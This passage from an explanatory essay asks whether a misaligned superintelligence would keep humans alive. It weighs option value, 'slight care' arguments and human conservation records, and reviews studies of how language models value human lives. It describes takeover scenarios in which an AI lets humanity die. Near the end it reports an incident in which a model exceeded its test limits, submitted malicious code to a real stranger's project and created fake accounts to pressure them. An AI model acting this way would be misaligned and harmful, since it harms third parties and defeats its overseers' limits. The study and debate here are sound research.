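Holding the option also becomes a much smaller sacrifice. For an AI bound for other galaxies, most of what it loses by keeping Earth livable comes from the delay at the start. After that, it gives up Earth's sunlight, which is less than 10⁻³⁰ of the output of all the stars it could reach. With the same *q* and *V* as before, the AI would do better to keep humans unless it was sure that the chance of their being valuable was below about one in five trillion trillion. Even a very good archive would make little difference, because the 1 percent it missed would be worth far more than the sunlight.

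An AI that stayed in the solar system would have less reason to keep humans while it was unsure of its goals. Leaving them Earth's sunlight would take half a billionth of its energy for as long as it kept them, so it would stop keeping them once the chance that they were useful to it fell below about one in 11,000. A superintelligence might also become certain that humans could do nothing for it, and then even the slightest use for their sunlight would be enough reason to stop keeping them.

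### Doubts that do not involve humans

An AI could be unsure of its goals without being unsure about people. An AI that a company trained to design computer chips, for example, might wonder whether it wants the most chips or the fastest ones, and never consider that it might want people. Its *p* would then be close to zero. In the worked example, it would let humans die if it thought the chance that they would prove valuable was less than one in 50,000.

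An AI trained on human writing would probably consider the possibility that its goals involve humans, since much of that writing concerns what happens to people. A model whose habits fit both "follow instructions" and "be helpful", like the imaginary assistant on LessWrong, would have more reason to consider it, because both goals involve humans. But "follow instructions" might require only a few people to give the instructions. The AI's doubt about its goals would protect most people only if some of its possible goals require most people to be alive.

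Many other things also have option value. Beetles, coral reefs, old cathedrals and the pattern of craters on the Moon might all prove useful. If the AI set aside a ten-billionth of its resources for each of ten million species, it would give up a thousandth of everything it had. Yudkowsky's example of Bernard Arnault and the $77 raises the same difficulty.

Most of these things are on Earth, though. By keeping Earth livable for humans, the AI would also keep millions of other species and the cathedrals without using extra resources, so their option value would count in favour of sparing Earth. This strengthens Chakrabarti's appeal on behalf of the biosphere. However, the AI could instead store many of the other species as frozen cells, and it might value a few of them more than humans.

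Resources have option value too. An unsure AI knows that energy and matter would be useful for almost any goal it might have, while humans would be useful for only some. If it waits, it permanently loses galaxies it could have used. The OECD describes a similar conflict in climate policy, where a country may never recover the money it spends on cutting emissions, but may never undo the warming if it waits. The AI cannot avoid both kinds of loss, so it has to compare their sizes. The formula does this by including the lost galaxies in *c*.

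### Goals that turn against humans

An AI unsure of its goals might discover that it wanted people gone. If a small chance that humans are valuable is a reason to keep them alive, a small chance that they are harmful should be a reason not to, and the two might cancel out. Turchin considers a version of this objection, which critics often raise against Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God.

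*Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation* (Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal, 1998) models a society that is using up a fixed stock of something such as oil. At an unknown future date, people may come to value oil more or less than they do now. If the possible increase and decrease balance on average, the society should use its oil at the same rate as if tastes would never change, because a change in how much people value the remaining oil would not alter the best way to spread it over time. For something that people value for its own sake as well as for use, such as a forest, the paper finds that uncertainty can justify keeping either more or less.

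The AI's case differs because what it learns would change what it does. Suppose it thinks it is equally likely to end up wanting humans alive or wanting them gone, and would feel equally strongly either way. If it never finds out which it wants, the two possibilities cancel, as they do for the oil. If it does find out, it can then keep humans or kill them accordingly, and it loses only a little by tolerating them until then. If it kills them now, it cannot keep them alive should it later want to. Turchin gives this reply, which is correct as long as humans cannot seriously harm the AI while it waits.

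Keeping humans alive in case the AI's goals turn out to require them would not necessarily be good for the humans, because those goals could involve hurting people.

### Noticing the doubt

All these calculations describe what an AI should do if it knows it is unsure and acts on that uncertainty. People often do neither. Henry wrote his paper, and Arrow and Fisher wrote theirs, because planners were treating uncertain values as if they were known, a mistake Fisher admits making himself.

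An AI might do the same. It could be wrong about its goals without doubting them, and so put *p* at zero and see no option to preserve. It might also notice its uncertainty but kill people out of habit, or in haste during the struggle for control. A capable AI would probably make fewer mistakes of this kind than a planner, because they would harm its own interests, but a single one could be enough to wipe out humanity.

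The letters are meant to put such doubts into an AI's training. Turchin estimates that publishing his raised humanity's chance of survival by about 1 percent, though he does not derive the figure from evidence. A model that learned from the 2023 letter might also learn from the comments beneath it, where the squiggle-maker explains why the argument would not hold it back for long.

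## Would a misaligned AI care about humans even slightly?

An AI that spares humans because it is unsure of its goals may stop once it becomes sure, but one that cares about humans even slightly could still keep them alive. In a 2023 reply to Soares's LessWrong post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano argued that a misaligned AI might well care that much. Soares and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, both responded to him.

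Christiano used "care" narrowly, to mean a willingness to use a tiny share of one's resources to help existing weaker agents get what they want. He set aside the possibility that an AI might want to harm people and asked whether it would be so indifferent to them that it would use them for their atoms.

### Christiano's argument

Christiano estimates that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources by killing everyone. Even a tiny preference for or against keeping humans alive would outweigh that gain. He therefore thinks people should argue about what an AI would prefer, not how useful it would find Earth's sunlight.

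He also expects an AI's preferences to be messy, as human ones are. The more separate preferences a mind has, the more likely it is that at least one of them favours existing people. For illustration, give an AI a million equally strong preferences, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being of this kind. If they arise independently, the chance that the AI has at least one is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 63 percent.

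That one preference might be worth a millionth of the AI's resources, a thousand times the most that Christiano thinks the AI would gain by killing people. But if all million preferences come from a single underlying goal, either all of them favour people or none do, and the chance that any do drops to one in a million.

An AI with many small preferences could also have some that are bad for people. One commenter asked why an AI with a trillionth of kindness would not also have a trillionth of pleasure in having power over others. Christiano agreed that an AI might care about humans in ways that conflict with what they want. But he thinks spite is unlikely because it would seldom help an AI during training. The commenter replied that AIs might develop spite if developers trained them to compete with one another.

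Christiano's main evidence is that humans, the only intelligent species we have observed, use more than a millionth of their resources to help weaker creatures. He thinks Soares and Yudkowsky are about 90 percent sure that an AI would use less than a trillionth of its resources this way. If so, they would have to be very confident that AIs will care a million times less than humans do.

He also does not think that evolution or training would remove such slight care. A rule of thumb from biology supports him. Natural selection can reliably eliminate a gene only if it reduces its carriers' reproductive success by more than about 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the size of the breeding population. Below that threshold, chance matters more than selection. For a population of 10,000, the threshold is one in 20,000, so a habit that reduced reproductive success by one billionth would fall below it by a factor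 of 50,000.

If an AI cared about human survival a billionth as much as everything else it wanted, it would act on that preference only when its options were otherwise almost exactly tied. This would hardly ever happen in training, so training would neither remove the preference nor reward it. Such slight care would have to be a by-product of something that training did reward.

Christiano suggests some reasons a misaligned AI might care slightly about humans. Developers train AI models to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and then reward the models for doing what people like. Being kind to humans, or at least appearing to be, is a very good strategy for a model trained this way. He says arguments about how humans differ from AIs might reduce the chance of slight care to 50 percent or somewhat lower, but that a chance near zero "seems like a joke".

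### Are humans a fair example?

Humans are only one example of a species that shows kindness, and they may be a misleading one. People might single out a trait because humans have it, then wrongly expect to find it in every other mind. Christiano accepts that this would be a mistake with art, which people ask about only because they happen to like it. But any species that built a powerful AI would wonder whether the AI would kill it, even if the species was not kind itself. People therefore have a reason to ask whether an AI would be kind that doesn't depend on humans being kind.

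Another objection is that human kindness is an accident of evolution. People evolved to love their children and relatives, and came to care about strangers and animals too, perhaps because a genome is too small to specify exactly whom to love. Christiano replies that AI training could produce similar accidents, and that nobody has shown why only evolution's accidents should lead to kindness. He adds that people can easily tell a relative from a stranger and still care a little about the stranger.

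He gives a similar answer to the objection that nobody knows how to align an AI. Nobody was trying to make humans kind when they evolved, but they became somewhat kind anyway. And if kindness were one of countless equally likely preferences, as some of his opponents suggest, it would be surprising to find so much of it in the only intelligent species we know.

Soares summarised the argument as starting from roughly a 50 percent chance that AIs would turn out kind like humans, which details about human history might lower to 10 percent but not to 0.1 percent. How far that chance should fall depends largely on how humans came to be kind.

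### Kindness as an accident

Yudkowsky thinks human kindness depended on a long series of accidents. *Human Values Are Contingent*, a page on the website for his and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes some of them. Our ancestors needed to predict one another, and because their brains were much alike, the easiest way to guess what another person felt was to use one's own brain as a model. But the brain did not keep the imagined feelings entirely separate from its own, so people wince when they see someone else drop a rock on their toe.

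In an early essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky explained why evolution produced empathy rather than something more precise, such as an abstract wish for one's relatives to get what they want. Such a wish would have required a definition of "wanting", whereas the machinery for mirroring other people's feelings already existed. It was a short step from feeling what relatives felt to caring about them, and then about allies.

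An AI does not start with a humanlike brain. It has no toes and feels no pain, so it must learn about people from the outside, and Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason for what it learns to turn into sympathy. They compare expecting sympathy to expecting a robot arm to contain blood because human arms do. *Niceness is unnatural*, another post by Soares, warns that different kinds of power could corrupt a mind very different from ours, and that people would not know to guard against them.

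Yudkowsky and Soares think accidents of culture also helped make humans care about outsiders. They say the Christian belief that God made all humans helped end most slavery, and they doubt that every cultural history would have led people to the same moral view. They would be sad but not shocked if only 1 percent of alien species cared about outsiders like us, and they think an AI is much less likely to care than an alien is.

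Christiano finds this unconvincing because Yudkowsky lists about ten causes of human kindness without showing that humans had an unusual number of them. If each cause adds a little kindness, other minds will probably have some causes of their own, and total kindness will vary less between kinds of minds than if there were only one cause. But if kindness requires all ten, and each independently has an even chance of occurring, only one mind in 1,024 will be kind. Christiano thinks the causes add up, whereas the story about slavery suggests that at least some forms of kindness need several steps in the right order. But ending slavery took much more than slight care, and someone could be willing to give up a billionth of their wealth for a stranger without believing that everyone is equal.

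The comparison with robot arms is also weaker for AIs that learn from human writing. A language model learns to predict what a person would write next, and then writes it. Whatever it uses to model a kind person can therefore affect its own behaviour directly. This is one way that understanding people could lead to caring about them, though it does not prove that the model cares about anyone, since an actor can play a kind person without being kind.

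### Training that does not stop

Christiano found one of Yudkowsky's arguments compelling. Evolution shaped human feelings when our ancestors were not very intelligent, and people then became powerful within a few thousand years, too quickly for evolution to change those feelings much. If evolution had continued longer, people might have learned to get the benefits of kindness by calculation and lost the feeling. Developers, by contrast, keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent.

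He thinks this would eliminate kindness only if kindness put the AI at a disadvantage in training. An AI that repeatedly lost rewards because it held back from harming someone would eventually stop holding back. But a preference worth only a billionth would almost never make it hold back. The argument therefore applies more to an AI with strong human sympathies than to one with a faint preference. It would also apply to slight care if that care were part of a stronger habit, such as honesty or helpfulness, that training gradually removed.

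### Would a superintelligence be ruthless?

Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, argues that today's fairly friendly language models are a poor guide to artificial superintelligence (ASI). Byrnes sees only two ways, in practice, for an AI to find actions that work when founding companies or inventing new sciences. It can imitate skilled humans, or it can want certain results and search for actions that will produce them.

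An AI that imitates people is not ruthless by default, because most people aren't, but an AI that searches for the most effective way to achieve a result will be ruthless unless its programmers find a way to prevent it. If they give it the goal of making someone happy, it may find that forcibly drugging that person works best. If they try to teach it not to lie, it may learn only to avoid getting caught.

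Byrnes thinks language models owe almost all their abilities to imitation, and that imitation cannot take an AI far beyond what humans already know. He concludes that a superintelligence, whether a modified language model or something new, would have to search for what gets results. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box, with a virtual world to experiment in, and opening it after the equivalent of thousands of years. To make the kind of progress humans have made, the models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, or their mistakes would accumulate. Byrnes argues that they would have to judge ideas by their results, and that over the centuries this would dilute what they had learned from people.

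One reader objected that humans in the box would also judge ideas by results, yet their social instincts would stop most of them from becoming ruthless. A language model might learn similar instincts by imitation and keep them while it learned from experience. The reader also noted that developers increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, which rewards an AI for successful results. Byrnes replied that language models can imitate a person as they were before and after a month of study, but not the general way people change as they learn.

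Even if Byrnes is right about the method, a ruthless AI could still care about humans. Ruthlessness concerns how an AI pursues its goals, and one of those goals could be to keep existing people alive. Such an AI would lie and steal to protect them if it had to. Byrnes's argument does more to weaken Christiano's claim that an AI would care slightly about humans because it learned by imitating them, since a superintelligence might no longer behave like the people it once imitated.

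An AI could also be good at cooperating without caring about anyone. In *Response to nostalgebraist*, Byrnes answers a blogger who is sure that superhuman AIs would see that constant betrayal leaves them all worse off. He replies that they could see this and cooperate purely out of self-interest, whereas humans have innate drives that make them value friendship and compassion for their own sake. A purely self-interested AI would have little reason to cooperate with people who had nothing left to offer it.

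### A narrow target

Soares doubts that an AI with some concern for people would have the right kind. He agrees that existing people would have a decent chance of enjoying their future if an AI used a trillionth of its resources to satisfy their wishes in exactly the right way, but he thinks getting this exactly right is the hard part. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he says that to keep humans alive, the AI would have to enjoy having them around more than anything it could make from their bodies.

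Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that partly succeeding at giving an AI human values is not the same as giving it a weak version of all those values. An AI that behaves well 95 percent of the time may have goals that happen to produce good behaviour in training but very different behaviour when it has more choices. They also suspect that picking up preferences from whatever one hears about is a human quirk, perhaps connected with peer pressure. Even if an AI did pick up a wish for "free people getting what they want", it might count nearly every living thing as a person and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals.

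Soares thinks slight care is almost as hard to produce as full alignment. If engineers could make an AI care about existing people in the right way, they would have solved most of the problem and would only need to make it care more. A reader of Greenblatt's notes made the same point and asked whether alignment would then be fairly easy.

Making AIs care strongly about humans might still be hard. But many AIs might end up caring slightly about people without anyone planning it or knowing how to make them care more. Greenblatt thinks such slight concern is reasonably likely even if companies do only the alignment work their business requires.

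Christiano also disputes that the target is so narrow. Someone who tries to help a weaker creature and finds that it hates the help will usually try something else. An AI could notice that people do not want to die without having a complete theory of what is good for them. Another commenter suggested an even simpler form of care, in which the AI gives people some resources and leaves them alone.

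Soares still expected an AI that cared about people to change them in ways they would not have chosen. But he said the discussion was moving him somewhat towards thinking that a random unfriendly AI would keep existing humans and change them, rather than kill them. He thought concern for agents that already exist might be common enough among possible minds to give this outcome at least a one-in-1,000 chance.

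### Would slight care last?

Habryka's main objection is that an AI about as capable as a human might value existing people's wishes, but would probably stop as it became far more intelligent and examined what it meant by "existing", "wishes" and "people". He expects his own values to change in this way. After enough thought, he might see no reason to favour creatures that happen to be alive today over better ones that could exist instead.

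Habryka compares this to religion. Someone from an earlier age might find it strange that modern people set nothing aside for the spirits that make plants grow. Modern people do this because they have stopped thinking of the world in those terms, not out of cruelty to the spirits. An AI might similarly replace its idea of a human with an ideal of its own. He suggests, very speculatively, that a language model's ideal might be a mind even better than ours at producing internet text.

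Christiano pointed out that this is mainly a prediction about how people would change if they thought for longer, and he did not believe they would lose 99 percent of their concern for existing creatures. Greenblatt agreed. He could imagine deciding that copies of himself should stop existing to free resources for something better, but he would probably still want to keep other people alive if they wished to live. He added that many agents will make commitments before they finish reflecting, and those commitments might protect people even if the values behind them later changed.

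An AI that cares slightly about people would have some reason to guard that care against change, because it would expect a future version of itself without it to let them die. But the AI would guard only goals it recognises as its own, and the AI Habryka describes thinks it has kept its goal and merely understood it better. A reader of Greenblatt's notes also gave about an even chance that an AI able to reason about its goals would end up pursuing only the strongest one, in which case slight care would disappear however it had arisen.

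Competition could also remove an AI's slight care for humans. If AIs keep building new AIs, those that put everything into gaining resources may outnumber the rest. Greenblatt replies that an AI with slight care can compete just as hard and act on that care once the competition is over. This works only if people are still alive by then, and they might not survive an extreme race between AIs.

### From a small weight to a small share

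Even if an AI continued to care slightly about humans, it would not necessarily give them a small share of its resources. Suppose it gives humans a weight of *w* = 10⁻⁹ and needs a share *c* = 10⁻¹⁰ of its resources to keep existing people alive. Let *x* be the share it uses for its other goals.

Suppose first that the AI's care is satisfied once existing people are alive. Killing them lets it use everything for its other goals, which is worth 1. Keeping them is worth

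1 − *c* + *w* = 1 − 10⁻¹⁰ + 10⁻⁹,

which is larger by 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. The AI keeps them because *w* is greater than *c*.

Now suppose that it cares about human-like minds in general, and always wants more of them. Let *y* be the share it uses for such minds, so that its total value is *x* + *wy*. If it moves 10⁻¹⁰ of its resources from its other goals to existing people, it loses 10⁻¹⁰ and gains only

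*w* × 10⁻¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁹.

The loss is a billion times the gain, so people get nothing. They would get nothing even if *w* were one half, because the AI would still get more value from using every unit of energy elsewhere. If *w* were above 1, the AI would fill the universe with whichever kind of human-like mind gave it the most value per unit of energy, and that might not be us.

A preference's share of the AI's resources does equal its weight if returns from each purpose diminish logarithmically. For example, if the AI spends a share *y* on a preference with weight *w* and the remaining share *x* on everything else, and its value is (1 − *w*) ln *x* + *w* ln *y*, where ln is the natural logarithm, the best choice is *y* = *w*. The same happens if the AI works like a parliament, with a separate budget for each preference in proportion to its weight. In either case, a preference with a weight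 of one billionth gets a billionth of the universe, but that preference may or may not be about existing people.

| What the AI cares about, with a weight of 10⁻⁹ | What existing people get if they need 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|
| Existing people staying alive, and no more than that | Survival |
| Existing people, with a fixed budget for them | Survival, and up to ten times the resources they need |
| Human-like minds, with a fixed budget for them | Possibly nothing, if other minds use the budget better |
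| As many human-like minds as possible, with no fixed budget | Nothing |

A reader of Greenblatt's notes used fruit to explain why an AI that cares slightly about humans might not use even a small share of its resources to preserve them. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents, and never tires of peaches, will buy only peaches rather than spend 1 percent of their money on apples. Preserving Earth might take just a billionth of the AI's resources, but that could still be a whole galaxy, which the AI might prefer to use for something else.

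Soares similarly argues that people may not pay even a small price for something if the money has a slightly better use. He might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if he could use the same $5 to help them develop into creatures that understood friendship.

Greenblatt answered that by slight care he means being willing to give up about a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, even after learning how vast they are. He agreed that an AI that cared only about how all matter ends up arranged would not keep humans alive. But people often care in this slight way, and he thinks even fairly strict utilitarians would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The reader thought this was natural for humans but not for a typical AI trained by reinforcement learning.

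Another reader of Redwood Research's notes gave an example of how large an absolute value would have to be. The AI loses 1 point for each person it kills, gains 1,000 for each star it uses for its own purposes, and gains 10 for each star it gives to humans. Killing eight billion people would therefore cancel out the gain from using eight million stars. The reader concluded that the AI would slow its expansion to keep people alive but give them nothing beyond what they needed.

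The AI in the example would not slow down for long. By Ord's estimate of 10²¹ reachable stars, it loses about 17 billion of them for each month it waits, so it would lose eight million in only about 20 minutes. To wait a whole month, it would have to value each life at more than 2,000 points, or two stars. The reader put the chance that an AI would have preferences like these at only about 1 percent. Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI would care slightly, as he defines it, at roughly 50 percent.

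### Would it find humans fascinating?

Some people hope that a superintelligence would keep humans alive because it found them interesting, even if it had no sympathy for them. Humanity would be the only civilisation the AI knew at first, and the one that made it, so a curious AI might want to watch what humans did next.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the If Anyone Builds It website that an AI need not feel curious. Chess programs win without the determination that a human champion needs, and an AI could likewise investigate the world because knowledge is useful, without finding any of it fascinating. Even an AI that valued fascination could probably use the matter and energy that sustain humans to build minds it found more interesting.

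Their second reply is strongest if the AI always wants the most interesting thing possible. An AI that valued variety would be more like a stamp collector, who may prefer a common stamp that completes a set to another copy of the rarest one. Humans would then only have to be more interesting than the dullest item in a collection that filled billions of galaxies, rather than more interesting than the best mind the AI could build.

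Fascination with humans is a weak reason for an AI to keep everyone alive. An AI that wanted to watch human societies might need only a reserve of a few thousand people, and one that wanted to know how those societies had worked might need only an archive. Its interest might also fade once it could predict what people would do. An AI that was extremely fascinated by people might want to experiment on them.

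### Too small to get round to

An AI could want people to live, have plenty of resources to spare and still let them die. Greenblatt points out that people and organisations are very bad at acting on tiny priorities that have little to do with their other work. Someone may sincerely intend for ten years to return a borrowed book and never do it, because on any given day finding the address seems like more effort than it is worth.

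An AI carrying out a long plan also has many chances to drop a small aim. If it must take 1,000 separate steps to protect humans and has a 99 percent chance of getting each one right, its chance of getting them all right is 0.99^1,000, or about one in 23,000. This assumes that one mistake is fatal and that the AI never corrects it, though a capable planner usually would.

One commenter argued that even deciding how much sunlight to leave for humans would take more computation than the sunlight was worth, because the AI would have to account for people in all its other plans. That seems unlikely for an AI with a Dyson swarm, since it could give the job to a small part of itself.

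Greenblatt thinks it plausible but unlikely that an AI would want to keep humans alive and never get around to it. An AI managing an enormous industrial expansion might be much better than people at handling millions of minor tasks, but it would have to protect humans before its factories made Earth unlivable.

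## What do human conduct and today's AI models show about slight care?

Christiano's argument for slight care depends partly on the claim that people use more than a millionth of their resources to help weaker creatures. Spending figures support this claim, though people have also wiped out many species for very little gain. The evidence on AI models comes from experiments that compare the models' statements about human lives with their actions.

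### Conservation and extinction

The Paulson Institute, The Nature Conservancy and Cornell University estimate that the world spent $124 billion to $143 billion on protecting other species and their habitats in 2019. That was roughly 0.15 percent of world output, which was about $87 trillion, and about 1,500 times Christiano's millionth. Much of the money protects forests and rivers that people want for themselves, but even if only a thousandth of it were spent for the animals' own sake, that would still be more than a millionth of world output.

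The same organisations found that governments spent two to four times as much on farming, fishing and forestry subsidies that harm wildlife. The International Union for Conservation of Nature lists roughly 900 species as extinct since 1500, including about 160 birds and more than 80 mammals, or 1 to 2 percent of each group. The true total is higher, because biologists have not described most species. But researchers at Newcastle University and BirdLife International estimate that conservation has prevented 28 to 48 bird and mammal extinctions since 1993, and that without it three or four times as many of these species would have died out.

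People have wiped out some species for very little gain. Sailors had killed most of the world's great auks, large flightless seabirds, for meat, oil and feathers. In 1844 fishermen strangled the last known breeding pair on an Icelandic island to sell them to a collector. People as a whole may care about weaker creatures and still fail to protect a particular one, because nobody who cares is there at the time. But an AI would find it harder to overlook humans than we did to overlook a seabird.

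The record is worse for the period when humans first spread across the world. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, roughly half of all mammal species heavier than 44 kilograms died out, partly because of hunting and, in some places, partly because the climate changed. All the other human species disappeared too, though Neanderthal DNA still makes up 1 or 2 percent of the DNA of most people outside Africa. But those hunters were often hungry and could not have known when a species was down to its last herd, whereas a dominant AI would have plenty to spare and would know exactly how many humans were left.

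### Horses and bison

The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915. By 1960, after cars and tractors had replaced them, it had about 3 million. There are now nearly 7 million horses, most of them for riding, racing or company. At the low point, Americans still kept about a ninth as many animals as before, out of affection and for sport, and they kept more as they grew richer. In 1971 Congress protected the wild horses of the West, which do hardly any work. The government spends more than $100 million a year on them, and removes horses when it thinks there are too many for the land.

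Hunters, mostly seeking hides, reduced the American bison from tens of millions to fewer than a thousand by the late 1880s. A few ranchers and zoos kept small herds, and today's bison descend from those herds. There are now several hundred thousand bison, though ranchers raise most of them for meat.

Both cases support the idea that a powerful species will often keep a remnant of a weaker one it no longer needs, but they give much less support to the idea that it will keep most of the weaker species' members alive.

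### Weaker peoples

Indigenous nations in what is now the United States lost almost 99 percent of their land, though people might be expected to treat other humans better than animals. Many of these nations now have no land that the federal government recognises. Brazil has done more to protect the land Indigenous peoples still have, and reserves over a tenth of its territory for them.

Survival International, a campaign group, counted at least 196 uncontacted peoples in 2025 and warned that half of them could disappear within ten years unless governments and companies changed course. Most of these groups live in the Amazon, where loggers, miners and ranchers want their land. India forbids anyone to approach North Sentinel Island, whose inhabitants attack visitors. After the islanders killed an American missionary in 2018, police arrested the fishermen who had taken him there, but the government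 did not prosecute any islanders and left his body on the island.

In the Brazilian state of Rondônia, one man lived alone in the forest for about 26 years, after settlers had probably killed the rest of his people. The government set aside some 80 square kilometres for him, a tiny share of Brazil's land, and kept others out until he died in 2022. The settlers who attacked his people wanted the land they lived on, so sparing them would have meant giving up much of what the settlers wanted. Similarly, several AIs that shared power might all be willing to preserve humans at a negligible loss to the group, while the one with factories nearest to the humans had a strong reason not to.

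### Farm animals

People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food. Most are chickens, and most chickens live in factory farms. People want to eat chickens, so the species is in no danger of extinction, but hardly anyone gives the birds what they would want.

Meat makes up very roughly 1 percent of world output, so factory farming shows that most people care less about chickens than about a gain of that size. It doesn't show that they would let chickens suffer for a billionth of their income. Factory farming and the conservation figures together suggest that human concern for weaker creatures is usually small, but far greater than the amount Christiano and Greenblatt think would be enough, in an AI, to save people from its industrial growth.

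Many people also say they care more than their shopping suggests. In 2008, 63 percent of Californian voters supported a law against keeping hens in cramped cages, although less than a tenth of the eggs sold were cage-free. Some voters may have been willing to pay more only if everyone else had to. Still, anyone who had seen only the vote would have badly misjudged what people bought, and researchers can easily misjudge AI models in the same way.

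### How models rank human lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure what language models value. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked which each would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question in both orders because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

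They then looked for scores that would explain the answers. Each outcome *x* gets an average score μ(*x*) and a spread σ(*x*), and the chance that the model picks *x* over *y* is

Φ[(μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))],

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the difference into a probability. If the average scores are equal, the chance is 50 percent. If they differ by as much as the square root in the formula, it is 84 percent. Contradictory answers would fit no set of scores well. The scores fitted larger models better, and the largest models preferred A to B, B to C and C to A less than 1 percent of the time.

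The scores also implied that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people. More reassuringly, larger models tended to give low scores to outcomes in which an AI gained power by force.

The score for saving *N* lives usually rose with the logarithm of *N*. If the curve held for very large numbers, an AI that valued humanity this way would get almost half as much value from keeping 40,000 people as from keeping eight billion (ln 40,000 is 10.6 and ln 8,000,000,000 is 22.8). It would have a strong reason to keep a reserve of people, but a much weaker reason to keep everyone.

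However, the exchange rates may largely reflect how the question was asked. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. When a five-point scale let it answer "No preference", it did so for every pair. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that 24 models, when allowed to answer neutrally, did so on between 48 and 100 percent of questions about their preferences. Rewording the original question also made GPT-4o's preferences between countries much weaker. A co-author of *Utility Engineering* later said that the exchange rates moved much closer to one when models could reason before answering.

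This criticism undermines the claim that GPT-4o values some nationalities more than others. It doesn't show that the model is indifferent to human life, since someone who values all lives equally would also choose "No preference". To learn whether a model would keep humans alive, researchers need to know how it weighs people against its other aims and whether it acts accordingly.

### Preferred outcomes that do not motivate

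Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they had said they preferred. They first ranked the preferences of seven models, using the same method as Mazeika and colleagues. Three of the four sets of outcomes were about saving the lives of people of different religions, people of different nationalities, and animals of different species, and the fourth was about government policies. The rankings were coherent and predicted 94 percent of the choices that weren't used to build them.

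Each model then wrote pairs of essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. For one entry in each pair, the prompt promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked highly if the entry won. For the other, the promised outcome was one the model had ranked low. A panel of three AI judges chose the better entry without seeing the promises. The researchers also tried other changes to the prompt.

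| First entry | Second entry | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|---|
| Promises an outcome the model ranked highly | Promises an outcome it ranked low | 51.2 percent |
| Urges the model to do its best | Does not | 76.8 percent |
| Calls the model "world-class" at the task | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2 percent |
| Promises money for a harmful cause | Names no cause | 40.5 percent |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The models wrote better when urged to, so they could evidently do better, but the preferred outcome made no difference. Many of the choices were between saving one group and saving another, and the models may not have cared which. But they also wrote no better with a highly ranked outcome than with none, so indifference between groups cannot be the whole explanation.

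The models did write worse for harmful causes. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to oppose, so the worse writing may reflect a trained reluctance to help with harm. That reluctance could still protect people, but only from actions the AI recognised as harmful. It might not lead an AI to build shelters or slow its factories so that people could live.

### Harm that helps with a job

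*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) tested how models choose between human safety and a goal. It put them in charge of imaginary farms, hospitals and other businesses, and made them choose between two plans. For example, one plan would raise a farm's crop yield but cause minor injuries to some workers, while the other would protect the workers but miss the target. In a second set of scenarios, the harm fell on cheap furniture or other objects instead of people, to test whether a model was protecting people or avoiding anything that resembled harm.

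Qwen-3-8B, a small open model, chose the safe plan in only 7 percent of the cases involving people. GPT-4o chose it in 44 percent, GPT-5 in almost 90 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 in 96 percent. But Claude Sonnet 4 also gave up its goal 87 percent of the time when this protected only objects, so its high score partly reflects a habit of choosing whatever looks harmless. All the models became more careful when the harmful plan would affect more people.

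When asked directly, the models judged harm much as people did. The less careful ones could recognise that workers would be hurt, but still chose the goal. Some became much less careful when Simhi and colleagues added a sentence stressing the goal's importance. However, the scenarios required only a choice between A and B, and a model might behave differently over a long task with real consequences.

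### The Mythos 5 incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond what the test allowed, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the stranger to accept it. The attack did no real harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

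During the attack, Mythos 5 described its target as a simulated character. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation to find out whether this mistake had caused the attack. They stopped the replay just before the model submitted the malicious code. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far, and the researchers edited this summary to make it clearer that the target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

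After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. But when allowed to continue, it attacked in every run, even after 16 edits. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to three runs out of 25. The instruction therefore restrained the model far more than the information that an attack would hurt somebody did.

Five of the six other models in the replays also often attacked in situations where they had said an attack would harm real people. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the attacks included any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. In the rest, the model never considered the person's interests, rather than weighing them and finding them too small.

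Järviniemi and colleagues also asked the models whether the target was real, and counted 15 kinds of bad argument in the answers. For instance, Mythos 5 argued that the project's owner must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI assistant, but human programmers use such files too. All the bad arguments they found favoured the conclusion that the person was simulated, which would have allowed the model to carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning", and think the likely motive was to finish the task.

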